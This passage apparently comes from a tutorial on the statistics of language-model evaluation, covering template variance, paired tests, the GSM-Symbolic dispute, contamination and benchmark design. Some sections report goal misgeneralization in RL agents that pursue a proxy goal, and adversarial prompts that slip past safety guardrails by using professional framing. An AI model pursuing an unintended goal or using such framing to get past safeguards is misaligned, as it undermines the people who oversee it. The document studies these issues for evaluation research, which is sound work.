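estimate of V = variance of f between templates − (estimate of W)/n.

The factor n/(n − 1) corrects for a small sample's tendency to understate the spread. The subtraction is there because the template averages would differ a little by chance even if all templates were equally hard. If the estimate of W is 0.10 and the variance of f is 0.06, then V is 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.05. With only 30 templates, this estimate could easily be wrong by a quarter. If V comes out negative, the evaluator can treat it as close to zero but should check it again with more templates.

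The evaluator then uses the costs to choose n. If a template costs as much as 50 calls, the best n is √(2 × 50) = 10. The number of templates depends on the precision required. A standard error of 2 points requires (0.05 + 0.01)/0.02² = 150 templates, at a total cost equivalent to 9,000 calls. A standard error of 1 point requires 600 templates and the equivalent of 36,000 calls. If the pilot shows that judges or prompt wordings cause most of the variance, the evaluator should spend money on those first.

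To compare two models, the evaluator should run the pilot on both and calculate the variances from the differences between their marks. These variances are often smaller than those of each model's own marks, because the same templates tend to be hard for both models. The evaluator should plan for the models that are hardest to separate, since a budget large enough to separate a strong model from a weak one may be far too small to separate the top two.

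Before the main test begins, the evaluator should decide when to stop. A sensible rule is to stop when the standard error reaches the target or the budget runs out, and to report the final standard error if it is still above the target. Stopping when a favoured model moves ahead is unfair, because the lead between two nearly equal models can switch several times as templates are added.

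## Testing whether a difference between models is real

Suppose two models, E and F, answer 20 instances of each of the same 100 templates, and E scores 5 points higher. E may be better across the whole family, or the templates drawn may happen to favour it.

### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

The psychologist Herbert Clark described this problem in 1973, in a critique of research on language. A study might test whether people read nouns faster than verbs by having 50 people read 20 of each. If the researchers happen to pick easy nouns, nearly every reader will read the nouns faster. Testing 500 readers would make the difference look more certain, but the nouns would still be unusually easy.

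Clark called this the *language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. A *fixed effect* is the effect of something researchers want to study in its own right, such as the difference between nouns and verbs. A *random effect* is the effect of something they sampled from a larger population, such as the individual words. The fallacy is to treat the words as fixed and then make a claim about words in general. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) applies Clark's argument to tests of language models, with templates in place of words.

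Suppose models E and F are equally good across the family, but each does better on some templates. One of them will almost always lead on a particular draw of 100 templates. Generating more instances from those templates measures that lead more accurately, and with enough instances even a tiny lead will look highly significant.

### Comparing two models on the same templates

To compare E and F, the evaluator subtracts F's percentage of correct answers from E's on each template. The average of the 100 differences is 5 points. If their standard deviation is 20 points, the standard error of the average is 20/√100 = 2 points. The average is then 2.5 standard errors above zero, and its approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 1 to 9 points.

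This is a *paired comparison*. An evaluator who looked only at the two final scores, each with a standard error of 2.35 points, might treat them as independent. The standard error of the difference would then be √(2.35² + 2.35²), or 3.3 points, and the gap would be only 1.5 standard errors. The paired calculation is more precise because

variance of the difference = variance of E + variance of F − 2 × covariance of E and F.

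Templates that are hard for E tend to be hard for F too, so the covariance is positive. The figures here imply a correlation of about 0.64 between the two models' results on the same template.

A third calculation treats the templates as fixed, so the only randomness is in the choice of instances. If W, the variance between instances of one template, is 0.10 for both models, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.10/2,000), or 1 point.

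| What the calculation assumes | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Templates fixed | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Templates sampled, models paired | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Templates sampled, scores independent | 3.3 | 1.5 |

A standard error of 1 point is correct for a claim about these 100 templates, but using it for a claim about the family is Clark's fallacy. The evaluator would declare a winner whenever the gap exceeded about 2 points, even though the gap between two equally good models typically varies by 2 points from one draw of templates to another. The evaluator would therefore declare a false winner in about a third of comparisons between equally good models, instead of the intended 5%.

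Pairing helps only when the two models tend to fail on the same templates. If E and F failed on unrelated templates, the covariance would be zero and pairing would not help. The score difference between the models varies across templates partly because of the interaction between model and condition, so the interaction that can reverse a ranking also makes the ranking harder to establish. Giving both models the same instances, not just the same templates, also helps because an awkward set of numbers then affects both.

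### Mixed-effects models and the template bootstrap

Subtracting averages works well when both models answer the same number of instances of every template. For less tidy data, researchers often fit a *mixed-effects model*, a statistical model that contains both fixed and random effects. Długosz and colleagues used one to compare a language model's answers to original questions with its answers to generated variants. In symbols, it is

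log(P/(1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁x + u,

where P is the chance of a correct answer, and x is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant. The term u is the *random intercept*. Each template has its own value of u, which makes it easier or harder than average. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which can take any value, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. The coefficient β₁ measures the effect of switching to a variant, and raising e to the power β₁ gives an *odds ratio*. If a model gets 80% of the originals right, its odds are 4 to 1. An odds ratio of 0.5 would reduce them to 2 to 1, or 67%.

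To compare E with F, the evaluator could instead let x indicate which of the two models gave the answer. But with only a random intercept, the regression lets templates differ in difficulty while keeping E's advantage in log-odds the same on all of them. If E is much better on some templates and worse on others, the usual standard error from the regression will be too small, close to the 1 point in the table. To avoid this, the evaluator can add a *random slope*, which lets the advantage vary from template to template, or estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap.

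The *template bootstrap* imitates drawing a new test. A computer draws 100 templates from the original 100 with replacement, so some appear more than once and about 37 do not appear. It keeps all the answers to a template together and recalculates the gap. Długosz and colleagues repeated these steps 2,000 times for each language model and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Drawing individual answers instead of whole templates would again give E and F a standard error of about 1 point. If ten templates are rewrites of one idea, the computer should draw those ten as one block.

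### The dispute over GSM-Symbolic

GSM-Symbolic shows how much the choice of test can matter. Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 variants from each of 100 templates, making 50 test sets with one version of every question. Of the 25 models in their table, 22 scored lower on the variants than on the original questions. Gemma2-9b fell from 87% to an average of 79.1%, while GPT-4o barely changed, from 95% to 94.9%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original questions had leaked into the models' training data. They also hypothesised that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

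The test for statistical significance was a one-sample t-test. It compared the average of the 50 variant scores with the score on the originals, which it treated as a fixed number. Phi-3.5-mini scored 88% on the originals, and its variant scores averaged 82.1% with a standard deviation of 3.38 points. The standard error is therefore 3.38/√50, or 0.48 points, which makes the drop of 5.9 points look like more than 12 standard errors.

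Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) criticised this analysis within weeks in *Towards more rigorous evaluations*. A later version in ICLR Blogposts, *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, is a tutorial on basic statistics for evaluators. According to Mirzadeh and colleagues, the critics argued that the comparison needs a two-sample test because it involves two data sets. The original score is also an estimate, and a score of 88% on only 100 questions has a standard error of 3.25 points. When this and the small uncertainty in the variant average are both included, the drop for Phi-3.5-mini is about 1.8 standard errors instead of 12, just short of the usual threshold.

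In the current version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that a model that truly understood a question would answer every version of it correctly, and a model that did not would answer none correctly. They compare this to a pupil who can do ten grade-school questions but not ten high-school ones. The pupil scores 50% every time, so it would be misleading to treat each answer as a coin toss. They then looked at variants that changed only the names, which removes the effect of harder arithmetic. Gemma2-9b did not always answer these correctly, even when it had answered the original correctly.

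This reply supports a different claim from the one in dispute. If a model answers a question correctly but fails when the names are changed, that is evidence of inconsistency, and no t-test is needed. But an inconsistent model may gain as many questions as it loses when the names change, leaving its average score the same. The argument that the original questions had leaked into the training data depends on the average being lower after the change.

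Długosz and colleagues re-ran the test on 20 of the 25 models, all of them free to download. Of the 20, 19 scored lower on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. When the researchers tested each model separately, the change was significant for 8.

With a 5% threshold, 20 tests produce one false alarm on average even if no model has changed. Długosz and colleagues therefore also applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction to their p-values. A p-value is roughly the chance of seeing so large a change if there were no real one. The correction multiplies the smallest of the 20 p-values by 20, the next smallest by 19, and so on. Only phi-2's change remained significant. The table shows all eight models, and its last column gives a further test that accounts for the size of the numbers in the questions.

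| Model | Originals | Variants | p-value | Corrected p-value | p-value allowing for number size, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60% | 39.7% | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87% | 79.4% | 0.013 | 0.250 | 0.239 |
| Gemma2-9b | 69% | 61.1% | 0.024 | 0.432 | 0.013 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36% | 27.5% | 0.025 | 0.432 | 0.207 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55% | 47.4% | 0.026 | 0.432 | 0.013 |
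| Gemma-2b | 19% | 12.0% | 0.030 | 0.443 | 0.081 |
| Mathstral-7B | 82% | 75.1% | 0.042 | 0.588 | 0.046 |
| Gemma-7b-it | 31% | 22.8% | 0.043 | 0.588 | 0.133 |

The other 19 models may also have done worse on the variants than on the original questions. The smallest significant drop was 6.88 points, and another model's drop of 7.08 points was not significant, so the test had little chance of detecting a drop much smaller than 7 points. Detecting smaller drops would require more templates, because most of the uncertainty comes from having just one original question per template, and extra variants would barely reduce it.

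Nineteen drops out of 20 are weaker evidence of a general decline than they may appear, because all the models answered the same 100 originals. If those questions happened to be easier than typical instances of their templates, nearly every model would do worse on the variants, even if it had memorised nothing. The chance of at least 19 drops would be about 1 in 50,000 if each score were equally likely to rise or fall and the models were independent. But counting the models as independent evidence would repeat Clark's fallacy, with models in place of readers.

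The originals do seem to have been easier in one respect. Długosz and colleagues compared the numbers in the questions and found larger ones in the variants, with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic of 0.12. This means that the share of numbers below a given cut-off is 12 percentage points lower in the variants at the point where the two distributions differ most. Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range of numbers did not increase significantly, although they acknowledged more three-digit answers. They were counting digits in the final answers, not the questions, so both descriptions could be accurate.

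Długosz and colleagues then added number size to their statistical model, measured as the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in a question. For the pencil problem, with its 4 boxes, 6 pencils and 5 given away, the sum is 2.08, and multiplying every number by ten raises it to 5.08. After this addition, four of the eight models no longer showed a significant change between originals and variants.

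That evidence is weaker than it seems. For Gemma-2b, the odds ratio moved only from 0.42 to 0.49, and the p-value crossed the threshold because it was already close. Number size explains more of the drop for Phi-3.5-mini, whose odds ratio moved from 0.33 to 0.59. It does not explain the drops for Gemma2-9b and Llama-3-8B, whose p-values fell.

Phi-2's results provide clearer evidence about arithmetic. It lost 20 points with the original prompt. Długosz and colleagues also asked it to write a Python function and let a computer do the calculation. It gained 3.6 points with one version of this prompt and lost 2.2 with another, and neither change was significant. This suggests that phi-2 often set up the right calculation but made arithmetic errors, although the new prompts also changed the format of its answers.

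Mirzadeh and colleagues doubted that arithmetic mattered much. They checked the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's answers and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. But small differences accumulate over several steps. If a solution needs four calculations and any error makes it wrong, 95.7% of solutions would be correct on GSM8K and 93.4% on GSM-Symbolic. Arithmetic errors could then account for about 2.3 of the 7.9 points the model lost.

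The two studies also disagree about individual models. Gemma-7b lost 24.4 points in the original study and only 0.3 in the re-run. Długosz and colleagues think the models' files may have changed since the first study, and that small differences in the prompts may also have had an effect. A copying error is another possibility, because Gemma-7b and Gemma-7b-it have identical variant scores and spreads in the original table.

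All 20 models are small by current standards and date from 2024 or earlier, so the re-run cannot show how today's leading models would do. However, Enevoldsen and colleagues still reported lower scores on generated questions in 2026.

### Variation between runs

A model's score can change between runs on the same questions. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) measured this variation by running every configuration 30 times on six sets of tasks. They compared 12 models, and ten reasoning strategies that all used GPT-4.1 Nano. A strategy might ask the model for one direct answer, or have it search through several possible solutions.

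On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the best strategy beat its nearest rival in 77% of paired runs, and the best model tested beat its nearest rival in 88%. An evaluator who ran each strategy once would therefore have had nearly a one-in-four chance of missing the better strategy.

Repeating the test a few times can fix this problem. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a 77% win rate means that the true gap is about 0.74 times the standard deviation of the difference between two single runs. Averaging five runs of each strategy would then put the strategies in the right order about 95% of the time. For the models, two runs of each would be enough. The results would still apply only to the questions tested.

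Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose the most likely next piece of text at every step, did not remove the variation. Potatmitis and colleagues suggest that one cause could be how providers group requests on their servers. This affects Mirzadeh and colleagues' argument about consistency, because they used the same setting for most of their models. Some of the failures on renamed questions might also have occurred if they had asked the original question again.

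Potatmitis and colleagues also broke down the variance in scores on individual items by source. Shifts affecting a whole run accounted for only 1.2% of it in the comparison of strategies and 0.6% in the comparison of models. About a quarter was unexplained, which presumably includes answers that change from run to run on the same question. These changes largely average out over a long test, and the template bootstrap allows for them because they add to the spread of the template scores. A shift that affects a whole run does not average out, however many questions the test has, so an evaluator can detect it only by running the test again.

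### Near ties

*Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* found that rankings stayed stable overall when only selected items were used. But pairs of models from different lines whose scores on the full benchmark were within one percentage point swapped places much more often than other pairs.

The study selected the half of each benchmark that showed the least sign of favouring one line of models. It chose these items using models from one group of owners and then scored models from other owners, to avoid choosing items that suited the models under test. It also drew 1,000 random halves with the same mix of subjects and difficulty, to see how many reversals a shorter test alone would cause.

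| Benchmark | Near-tied pairs | Reversed on selected items | Reversed on random halves (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 308 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 2,226 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 3,235 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 4,533 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 5,574 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

On MMLU-Pro, the order of two near-tied models on the full benchmark predicted their order on the selected items little better than chance. On WinoGrande, the selected items reversed no more pairs than random items did, but a random half of the items still reversed a third of the pairs. New questions would probably reverse more, because every item in the random halves also counted towards the full score.

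The selected items are not a better test than the full set, because they may leave out subjects in which one line of models is truly stronger. No line gained on all five benchmarks. Near-tied models from the same line also switched order more often on the selected items than on random halves, so differences between lines explain only part of the result. The reversals mean that the published order of two models less than a point apart depends heavily on which items the benchmark's makers happened to include.

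### Intervals on ranks

A test may not be able to separate every pair of models in a ranked table, even though the ranking implies that it can. Suppose that three models score 74, 71 and 68, and that the standard error of each difference is 2 points. The middle model is only 1.5 standard errors from each of the others, so it is not clearly separate from either. The first and third are 3 standard errors apart, so the test does separate them. The evaluator cannot sort these models into distinct groups, because the middle one would belong with both of the others.

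The evaluator can instead give each model a range of ranks. A model's best rank is one more than the number of models that are significantly better, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse. The model with 74 would rank 1–2, the one with 71 would rank 1–3, and the one with 68 would rank 2–3.

A ranking of 20 models involves 190 pairs, and a 5% threshold would produce up to nine or ten false differences if the models were all equal. The evaluator should therefore apply a correction such as Holm–Bonferroni to the pairwise tests. The template bootstrap is another way to get the ranges. It ranks all the models again on each resampled set of templates, and the evaluator reports the middle 95% of each model's ranks. All models must use the same resampled templates in each round to preserve the pairing. The near-tie study cites work by Neuhof and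 Benjamini (2026) showing that groups of related items can widen the uncertainty in ranks, which is another reason to resample such groups together. These ranges account only for the choice of templates, not for other changes such as a different judge, which can also reorder models on a safety test.

When two models' ranges overlap and their difference is not significant, the evaluator should declare a tie and publish the interval for the difference. A tie can mean the models are practically equal or the test was too small. If the interval runs from −1 to 2 points and a gap of less than 3 wouldn't matter to anyone, the evaluator can treat the models as equal and choose on price or speed. If it runs from −3 to 9, the higher-scoring model may be well ahead, and the evaluator needs more templates to find out.

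## Detecting and preventing overfitting to the test

A statistically clear lead can still disappear on new material. A model may correctly answer 19 to the problem about Maya's pencils because its training data included that exact question, which researchers call *contamination*. Its developer may have expected a test of school word problems and trained the model on thousands of them. Or the model may have learned to multiply the first two numbers and subtract the third, a shortcut that works for every instance of the template.

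Changing the numbers catches a model that has memorised the answer 19. It makes little difference to a model trained on thousands of word problems, because the new instances resemble the problems it was trained on. New numbers also cannot expose the shortcut, which gives the right answer to all 14,400 instances. To expose it, the evaluator has to change the template, for example by having Maya's aunt give her 5 more pencils. The correct answer is then 29, but the shortcut still gives 19.

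A model trained for school word problems has not overfitted if people will use it for those problems, just as a traffic controller built only for Salt Lake City has not overfitted if it will be used there. The model's score is misleading only when readers take it as evidence of general mathematical ability.

### How many levels an agent needs to see

Reinforcement learning researchers have used video games to study the memorisation of test conditions. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and collects a coin at the far right. A program generates each level from a seed, so researchers can train an agent on a chosen number of levels and test it on new ones. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues did this with a small neural network and a deeper one in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The table shows the percentage of levels solved, averaged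 over five seeds.

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

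Agents that had almost perfectly mastered 100 training levels failed on a third of new ones. A deeper network needed about 4,000 training levels to bring its scores on old and new levels within two points of each other, and a small network needed about 16,000. In a maze game, an agent trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones, and it took 64,000 training mazes to bring the gap below one point.

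Testing on the training levels also hid most of the difference between the networks. After training on 500 levels, they were 1.3 points apart on those levels and 9.7 points apart on new ones.

An agent that fails on a new level may fail harmlessly or dangerously. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained agents to reach a goal on a five-by-five grid without stepping on a lava square. They counted running out of time, an acceptable failure, separately from touching the lava, a catastrophe. After training on 1,000 grids with DQN, a standard method, agents still walked into lava on new ones, even though agents could perform perfectly on their training grids.

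Averaging the estimates of nine separately trained networks made catastrophes on new grids much rarer. So did training a second network to recognise and block dangerous moves, although with more than 100 training grids the agent then solved fewer new grids than standard DQN. In a simplified CoinRun with 10 to 200 training levels, averaging did not significantly reduce catastrophes. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is because an agent in CoinRun jumps several steps before it lands in the lava, whereas on the grid the fatal move comes immediately before the harm.

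These agents were tiny by current standards, so the number of levels they needed is not a guide to how much data a language model needs. But counting dangerous failures separately is still useful for language models.

### What the agent had learned about the coin

Cobbe and colleagues drew their training and test levels from the same generator, which always put the coin at the far right. An agent could succeed by learning either to collect coins or to run right, and testing it on more levels from that generator would not show which it had learned. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on ordinary levels and tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

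Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. They found it in other games too. In one maze, they trained a mouse to reach cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it kept going to that corner after they moved the cheese. Another agent learned to reach a yellow line. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time.

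The average score can conceal this failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study named after the game, an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels. A program that only moved and jumped rightwards at random collected it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay in its path. The agent's small advantage could come from avoiding obstacles rather than from seeking the coin. An evaluator who suspects a shortcut should therefore work out what score the shortcut alone would earn.

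A little variation in training fixed much of the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate study, repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent coped with coins anywhere. In the cheese maze, however, the mouse kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region. The amount of variation an agent needs therefore depends on the task.

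### Seen items and near-copies in language models

Contamination does not always make a ranking unreliable. For image classifiers, *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) cites a series of studies in which scores on two widely used benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, closely tracked scores on new images collected in the same way. The paper describes the risk as much larger for language models, which train on text from the whole internet.

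One way to detect memorised questions is to hide a part that a model could not work out from the rest and ask the model to supply it. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applied this test to three models, using newly generated questions and questions from three existing benchmarks. All three models correctly supplied the hidden parts much less often on the new questions. This is good evidence that the models had not memorised the new wording, but they could still have been trained on many similar questions.

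In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for *semantic duplicates*, training items that are worded differently from a test question but teach a model how to solve it. "Omar fills 4 trays with 6 eggs each and drops 5 eggs" would be a semantic duplicate of the pencil problem. They searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 and found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of problems from the programming site CodeForces. They also reproduced the filters that developers use to remove test questions from training data, and found that no single filter caught more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

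They then trained Olmo 3 on copies of half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems in story form, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. Exact copies and reworded versions had similar effects. On MBPP, exact copies raised accuracy by 17 points on the training half and 9 points on the unseen half. Training on text that was similar to MuSR only in topic barely changed the score.

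A fresh set of questions of the same kind would have shown most of these gains too, so it would not have revealed them as overfitting. Scores on related benchmarks mostly stayed flat, which suggests that the model had learned to answer that kind of question rather than a general skill. But these benchmarks were weak checks. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the one related to MuSR, where guessing gives about 24%, so a real improvement in reasoning might not have shown up.

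Accuracy on unseen MuSR questions still rose by 10 to 11 points when semantic duplicates made up only 4 in every 10,000 training items, a rate based on the Olmo search. Spiesberger and colleagues had found no MuSR duplicates in Olmo's own data, so this result shows how such exposure would affect accuracy but is not evidence that it raised Olmo's published score.

Finding a test question in a model's training data does not by itself prove that the score is too high, because later training can also weaken the effect of contamination. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found that further training on fresh data diluted the effect, and that fine-tuning on a benchmark's training questions could lower the test score by overwriting memorised test problems. The experiments used models of up to 344 million parameters, so the size of these effects may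 differ in larger models.

### Why a generator does not guarantee fresh questions

Evaluators can reduce contamination by generating new test instances, but how well this works depends on how large the family is and what the evaluator publishes. If the generator's code is public, a developer can run it and train on the output. Even a published sample may cover most of a small family. The pencil template has 14,400 instances, but each calculation appears in 20 of them with only the name changed, so there are just 720 different calculations. If an evaluator publishes 2,000 random instances, they will include about 94% of those calculations, so nearly every new question will repeat a published calculation, usually with a different name.

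An evaluator can check for leaks by publishing some seeds and keeping others private. If a later model scores higher on the public instances than on the private ones, it has probably seen the public ones. Suppose there are 100 templates, each with 20 public and 20 private instances. With the same invented variances as before, the standard error of the gap between the public and private scores is 1 point, so the evaluator would usually detect an inflation of 3 points. The difficulty of the templates cancels out because the public and private instances come from the same templates.

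This check cannot detect a shortcut such as "multiply, then subtract", because the shortcut works equally well on both sets. A gap of zero shows only that the published instances did not raise the score.

### Were the new guardrail prompts simply harder?

A *guardrail model* screens requests to a chatbot and blocks harmful ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guardrail models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The table gives Young's results for the nine models with published gaps. The last column is recalculated for harmful prompts alone.

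| Guardrail model | Public prompts | New prompts | Drop in points | Drop on harmful prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | −4 to 5 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 3 to 12 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | −6 to 3 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 0 to 9 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 31 to 40 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 18 to 27 |
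| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 22 to 31 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 39 to 48 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 53 to 62 |

Qwen3Guard-8B came first on the public prompts and fifth on the new ones. Kendall's tau between the two rankings is only 0.06. Young suggests that the models may have overfitted to the public benchmarks or trained on their prompts, but acknowledges that the study cannot prove contamination.

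Part of the drop comes from the mix of prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless ones that a guardrail should allow, but only 10 of the 145 new prompts are. A guardrail that allowed everything would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a drop of 31 points without any overfitting.

The last column removes this effect by using each model's overall accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts. It gives ranges because each model could have classified anywhere from 0 to 10 of the harmless new prompts correctly. The drop for LlamaGuard-3-8B almost disappears. This model lets through most harmful prompts, old and new, and most of its public score came from harmless ones. The drop for Qwen3Guard-8B remains above 50 points, so the mix of prompts cannot explain it.

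The new prompts also differ in style. Many public prompts ask openly for something harmful, such as a program that hijacks computers, while the new ones often put the request in a professional setting, such as a supposed vendor asking how to get into a company's database. Young wrote the new prompts to try out attack styles that seemed likely to work. Some are arguably harmless, such as "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?" Allowing this question is not clearly a mistake, although the annotators agreed closely on the labels.

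The new prompts were therefore probably harder, and the study cannot separate the effect of difficulty from that of overfitting. Greater difficulty may not affect every model equally. Even if neither had trained on the public set, a guardrail that relies on openly harmful words would see its score drop far more on the professional prompts than one that blocks about half of all prompts.

An evaluator could test whether memorisation or style explains a model's results by using four groups of prompts: the public prompts, the same requests rewritten in a professional setting, new requests that are openly harmful, and new requests in a professional setting. If the model has memorised the public prompts, it should do worse on new openly harmful requests than on the public ones. If style is the problem, it should do worse on professional wording whether the request is old or new.

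### Giving every model the same preparation

Developers prepare their models for benchmarks to different degrees, which can change the ranking even if no test question has leaked. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried to remove this difference by preparing all the models themselves. They used 24 benchmarks that come with separate training questions, and trained a separate copy of each of 61 models for each benchmark, which produced 1,464 trained models. All the models tested on a benchmark were trained on the same questions, and the researchers chose the best version of each using a third set of questions before running the test.

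After the extra training, Kendall's tau between the model rankings on two benchmarks averaged 0.76, up from 0.52 before it, and it was higher for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. If there are no ties, the average share of model pairs ranked in opposite orders on two benchmarks fell from 24% to 12%. Tau between the two mathematics benchmarks rose from 0.55 to 0.84. NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, had the lowest average tau with the other benchmarks before the training, and its average rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

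The result suggests that unequal preparation causes much of the disagreement between benchmarks. Some of that preparation may just be knowing the expected answer format. The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores after training. If that factor is largely size, the benchmarks could agree much less about the best few models. Zhang and colleagues also excluded six benchmarks because of training anomalies, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve.

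Train-before-test helps someone choose a model to adapt to a new task. It measures what a model could do after more training, so it doesn't rank finished products as people will use them. The evaluator also needs a way to train each model, which developers of closed models may not offer. In a safety test, the extra training could change the behaviour the evaluator wants to measure.

### Developers who prepare for the test they expect

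Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation* (2026), treat testing as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter to society. If it announces which tasks it will use, the developer's best strategy is to train for those and neglect the rest. If it draws tasks at random and in private, the developer has to prepare for everything that might come up, which can include tasks the evaluator has never thought of. The benefit depends on what the developer believes might be tested. A developer who knows that every question will come from the pencil template has no reason to prepare for anything else, even if the numbers are random.

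The developer also learns something about future tests from each round. Truong and colleagues prove an upper limit on the resulting loss to society when the evaluator never changes its pool of tasks. As a share of its maximum, the limit is m/(m + F), where F is the number of tasks that matter and m is the number of draws the developer has seen. With 400 tasks, the limit reaches 17% after ten rounds of 8 draws and 44% after ten rounds of 32 draws. The larger draw halves the standard error of each round's score, so an evaluator has to give up some precision to keep the test unpredictable.

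Drawing new instances from the same pool does not solve this problem. The evaluator also has to find out what the pool leaves out, for example from reports of failures in use, and add it. In simulations based on the MMLU-Pro question set, the loss kept growing without such corrections, but rose and then fell with them. Results were worst when the evaluator revealed many tasks and rarely updated the pool, as Truong and colleagues say many benchmarks do.

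The argument is mainly theoretical. The simulated developers divided a fixed budget among eight skills, and nobody trained a real language model in response to a real private test. Adding tasks is also slow. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a large public evaluation project, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

### Safeguards and their costs

The easiest safeguard is to draw new instances for each round, which prevents a model from benefiting from memorised answers if the family is large enough. However, this makes scores from different rounds slightly harder to compare. With 100 templates and 20 instances of each, redrawing the instances typically changes a model's score by about 1 point between rounds. Replacing the templates as well changes it by about 3.3 points, so a small improvement over the previous round may be due to chance.

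The evaluator can also publish the templates but keep the parameter ranges private. Developers might prepare a model using problems with 2 to 10 boxes of pencils, while the test uses 11 to 15. As with GSM-Symbolic, a lower score could be due to harder arithmetic, so the evaluator should also test the model on the calculation alone. Private ranges also prevent outsiders from auditing the test. The evaluator can partly solve this problem by giving the ranges to an independent auditor, or by publishing them after the round and using new ones next time.

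*Held-out combinations* avoid the problem of harder numbers because each individual value is familiar. They are particularly useful when two parameters tend to occur together. Suppose that in every public instance of the locked-account test, the user trying to get into a former partner's account is impatient and the user who owns the account is polite. A model could learn to refuse impatient people. Testing an impatient owner and a polite user who doesn't own the account would expose this, much as moving the coin did in CoinRun. However, the evaluator has to guess which features a model might confuse, and each held-out combination leaves a gap in the public test.

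Keeping whole templates private protects best against shortcuts that work on every instance of a template. It also takes the most work of any safeguard, and a template stops being secret once its instances leak. The private templates should have different writers from the public ones, since one author may repeat the same habits in both sets.

Splitting the templates also reduces precision. With the same invented variances, if 70 of 100 templates are public and 30 are private, the drop in one model's score between the two sets has a standard error of about 5 points. A drop of less than 10 points could therefore mean only that the private templates happened to be harder. Comparing the drops of two models on the same split helps. If model E drops by 15 points and model F by 3, harder private templates alone are a less likely explanation, although they can still affect models unequally.

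The evaluator can also include a small fixed set of instances in every round. If new models score 4 points higher than last year's on a new draw but no higher on the fixed set, the new draw was probably easier. The fixed set needs to be private, and even then it becomes less trustworthy with use. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* cites earlier work warning that developers can collect training data from the questions people send to closed models, so each test may reveal the set to the developers. If scores on the fixed set rise from round to round while scores on equally difficult new draws do not, the evaluator should retire it, but first run it and its replacement on the same models for one round so that later scores remain comparable with earlier ones.

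## Varying wording, format, scaffold and judge in safety benchmarks

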